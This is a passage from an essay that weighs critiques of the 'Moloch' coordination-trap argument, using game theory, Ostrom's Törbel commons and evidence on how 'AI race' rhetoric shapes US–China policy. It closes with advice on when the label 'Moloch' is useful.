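One way to decide between this view and Wilberg's, that a force pushes cooperation down, is to ask whether an institution lasts once people have built it. Medical journals that require researchers to register their trials have little reason to stop while the other leading journals require it too. That case fits Ngo's comparison, because the hard part was establishing the requirement. The voluntary Filter Pact on the lake fits Wilberg's view, because it fell apart when every member gained by leaving. Ngo is therefore mostly right about stag hunts and missing institutions, and Wilberg about selection and prisoner's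 dilemmas without enforcement.

A reader of Ngo's dialogue suggested splitting Mot into smaller gods that people could kill one at a time. The god of smallpox, for example, is already almost dead.

### How selfish people are and how hard they compete

José Luis Ricón, who writes Nintil, thinks the essay assumes that people are completely selfish, and that its conclusions would change if they were only 95% selfish. The conclusion of the lake example would stay the same, because a 95% selfish owner would value each neighbour's dollar at five cents, and it would take about 30 cents to change what the owner does.

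Ricón's other solution is a contract that binds the thousand owners only if all of them sign, and that a court then enforces. It works even if the owners are entirely selfish. One owner might still refuse to sign unless the others pay, and Ricón would leave that to the court. His solution therefore depends on having a court, which two rival superpowers don't have.

He also suggests a way out for the country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks. One evening you tell your family that the system is absurd. They agree, and nobody wants to kill a relative. They tell their friends, and eventually the whole country knows that everybody hates the rule. This could work, but it takes a lot of trust. If each conversation is 99% safe, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the first hundred people will inform on the rebels.

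Ricón thinks the essay makes its problem look bigger by mixing bad incentives with ignorance (as in the dollar auction), irrationality and human biology.

Zvi Mowshowitz's "Moloch Hasn't Won" attributes the essay's gloom to a different assumption, that competition is nearly perfect. In a perfectly competitive market, many firms sell identical products, customers are fully informed and anyone can enter, so prices fall to cost and no firm can afford to be generous. Real markets are rarely like this. Mowshowitz finds that most of the traps on Alexander's list have not led to the outcomes Alexander describes: few employers pay only the minimum wage, many families spend reasonable amounts on housing, and most military budgets are a modest share of the economy.

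His sequel, *Perfect Competition*, puts the argument more formally. Perfect competition would destroy everything people value except what helps them compete. People still have things they value, so competition must be imperfect. *Moloch and multi-level selection*, summarising his case, adds that conditions keep changing, so there may be no final state for competition to reach.

This is a good argument against despair about the present. It is weaker against Alexander, who also thinks that competition is imperfect and gives four reasons why, but claims that technology will remove them.

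Mowshowitz also suspects that people often give up what they value to show others they have done so, rather than to become more efficient. He admits he hasn't yet justified this. If he is right, an employer who makes everyone work late may be losing money, and a rival could do better by sending people home.

### Cooperation and temporary abundance

Wilberg's general reply to critics who point to the cooperation around us is that they must also show it doesn't depend on a temporary surplus, such as the one fossil fuels have provided. Robin Hanson calls our period a "dream time" because its surplus is temporary.

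But people also cooperated when they were poor. In Törbel, a Swiss village that Elinor Ostrom describes, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. Villagers were still enforcing it in the twentieth century, after centuries without fossil fuels in which a bad harvest could mean hunger. It helped that they shut out newcomers and that many married late or emigrated, so the population grew slowly. Cooperation can therefore last without abundance, at least in a group that can control its membership.

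Törbel offers little evidence about a world in which anyone can copy a digital worker in minutes. Among the critics, Ricón makes an exception for emulated humans and a badly designed superintelligence, and Mowshowitz grants that his reply won't work against a very powerful AI. They therefore disagree with Alexander mainly about whether the present is already a trap, and much less about what advanced AI could do.

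### When talk of a race feeds the race

A situation's name can change how people behave in it. In 2004 Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross reported an experiment in which students played the same prisoner's dilemma under two names. About two thirds cooperated at first in the "Community Game", but only about a third did in the "Wall Street Game". In 2012 Tore Ellingsen and colleagues found a similar effect, which disappeared when the players moved one after the other. The names had apparently changed what players expected of each other, not how much they wanted to cooperate.

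Expectations about the other side matter most in a stag hunt. The AI race example is a stag hunt when the chance of disaster is 20%, and a government should then pause if it is at least 44% sure that its rival will. If talk of an unstoppable race lowers its confidence from 50% to 40%, it should build, although the rival has done nothing new. At a 5% chance of disaster, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, so the talk doesn't change the government's best choice. In chicken, a convincing threat to race could make the other side hold back.

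Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race. The dangers they considered include cutting corners on safety. China may not be racing towards superintelligence now, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the country may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race takes hold.

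There is some evidence that the rhetoric affects policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in May 2026, describes a 2024 campaign against a California safety bill, in which opponents warned that the bill would let China take the lead. China's main AI plan, meanwhile, focuses on using the technology across the economy and doesn't mention AGI. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the new American AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it very hard to argue for safety measures in China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the same rhetoric as a tool against regulation in both countries.

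This evidence has limits. The Transformer article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it is not independent support for his earlier warning. Also, politicians who already oppose regulation may use the race as an excuse, in which case dropping the word would change little.

An early survey experiment, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, found that a message urging Americans to stay ahead of China hardly changed their views, while a message about the risk of a catastrophic war reduced support for more military spending on AI by 27%. But everyone in the survey, including the control group, had first read that an AI arms race was beginning, so the experiment can't show how that idea alone affects people's views.

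The American public doesn't seem to put winning the AI race above everything else. In June 2026, 43% of adults told Pew Research Center it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, an April poll, most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

In September, President Trump rejected the AI companies' call for a slowdown, and competition with China was a central reason, according to Garekar (2026) in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. But a government that believes it is in a race can still accept some restraint. In June, Trump had signed an order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically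 shifts the administration's stance*.

All of this concerns the word "race", and nobody seems to have tested whether "Moloch" has the same effect. There is reason to worry that it does, because the name suggests an enemy that only a god could defeat, and a negotiator who thinks people can't defeat it is unlikely to spend years on an inspection agreement.

### When to use the word

The label "Moloch" is useful at the start of an inquiry, when a situation persists although the people in it dislike it and nobody yet knows why. Anyone predicting what will happen, assigning blame or proposing a remedy should first name the mechanism. They can find it by asking what would happen to one party that refused to go along, and then what would happen if all the parties refused at once.

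If several mechanisms are at work, it is better to name each one where it applies. Researchers have done something similar with the term "arms race". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that they tend to reject it for AI as a whole, because AI has so many uses besides weapons, but accept that there could be an arms race in military AI.

The more specific claim should be possible to prove wrong. For example, "Each company would delay its next model if it could confirm that the others were delaying theirs" is much easier to test than "The AI race is Moloch."
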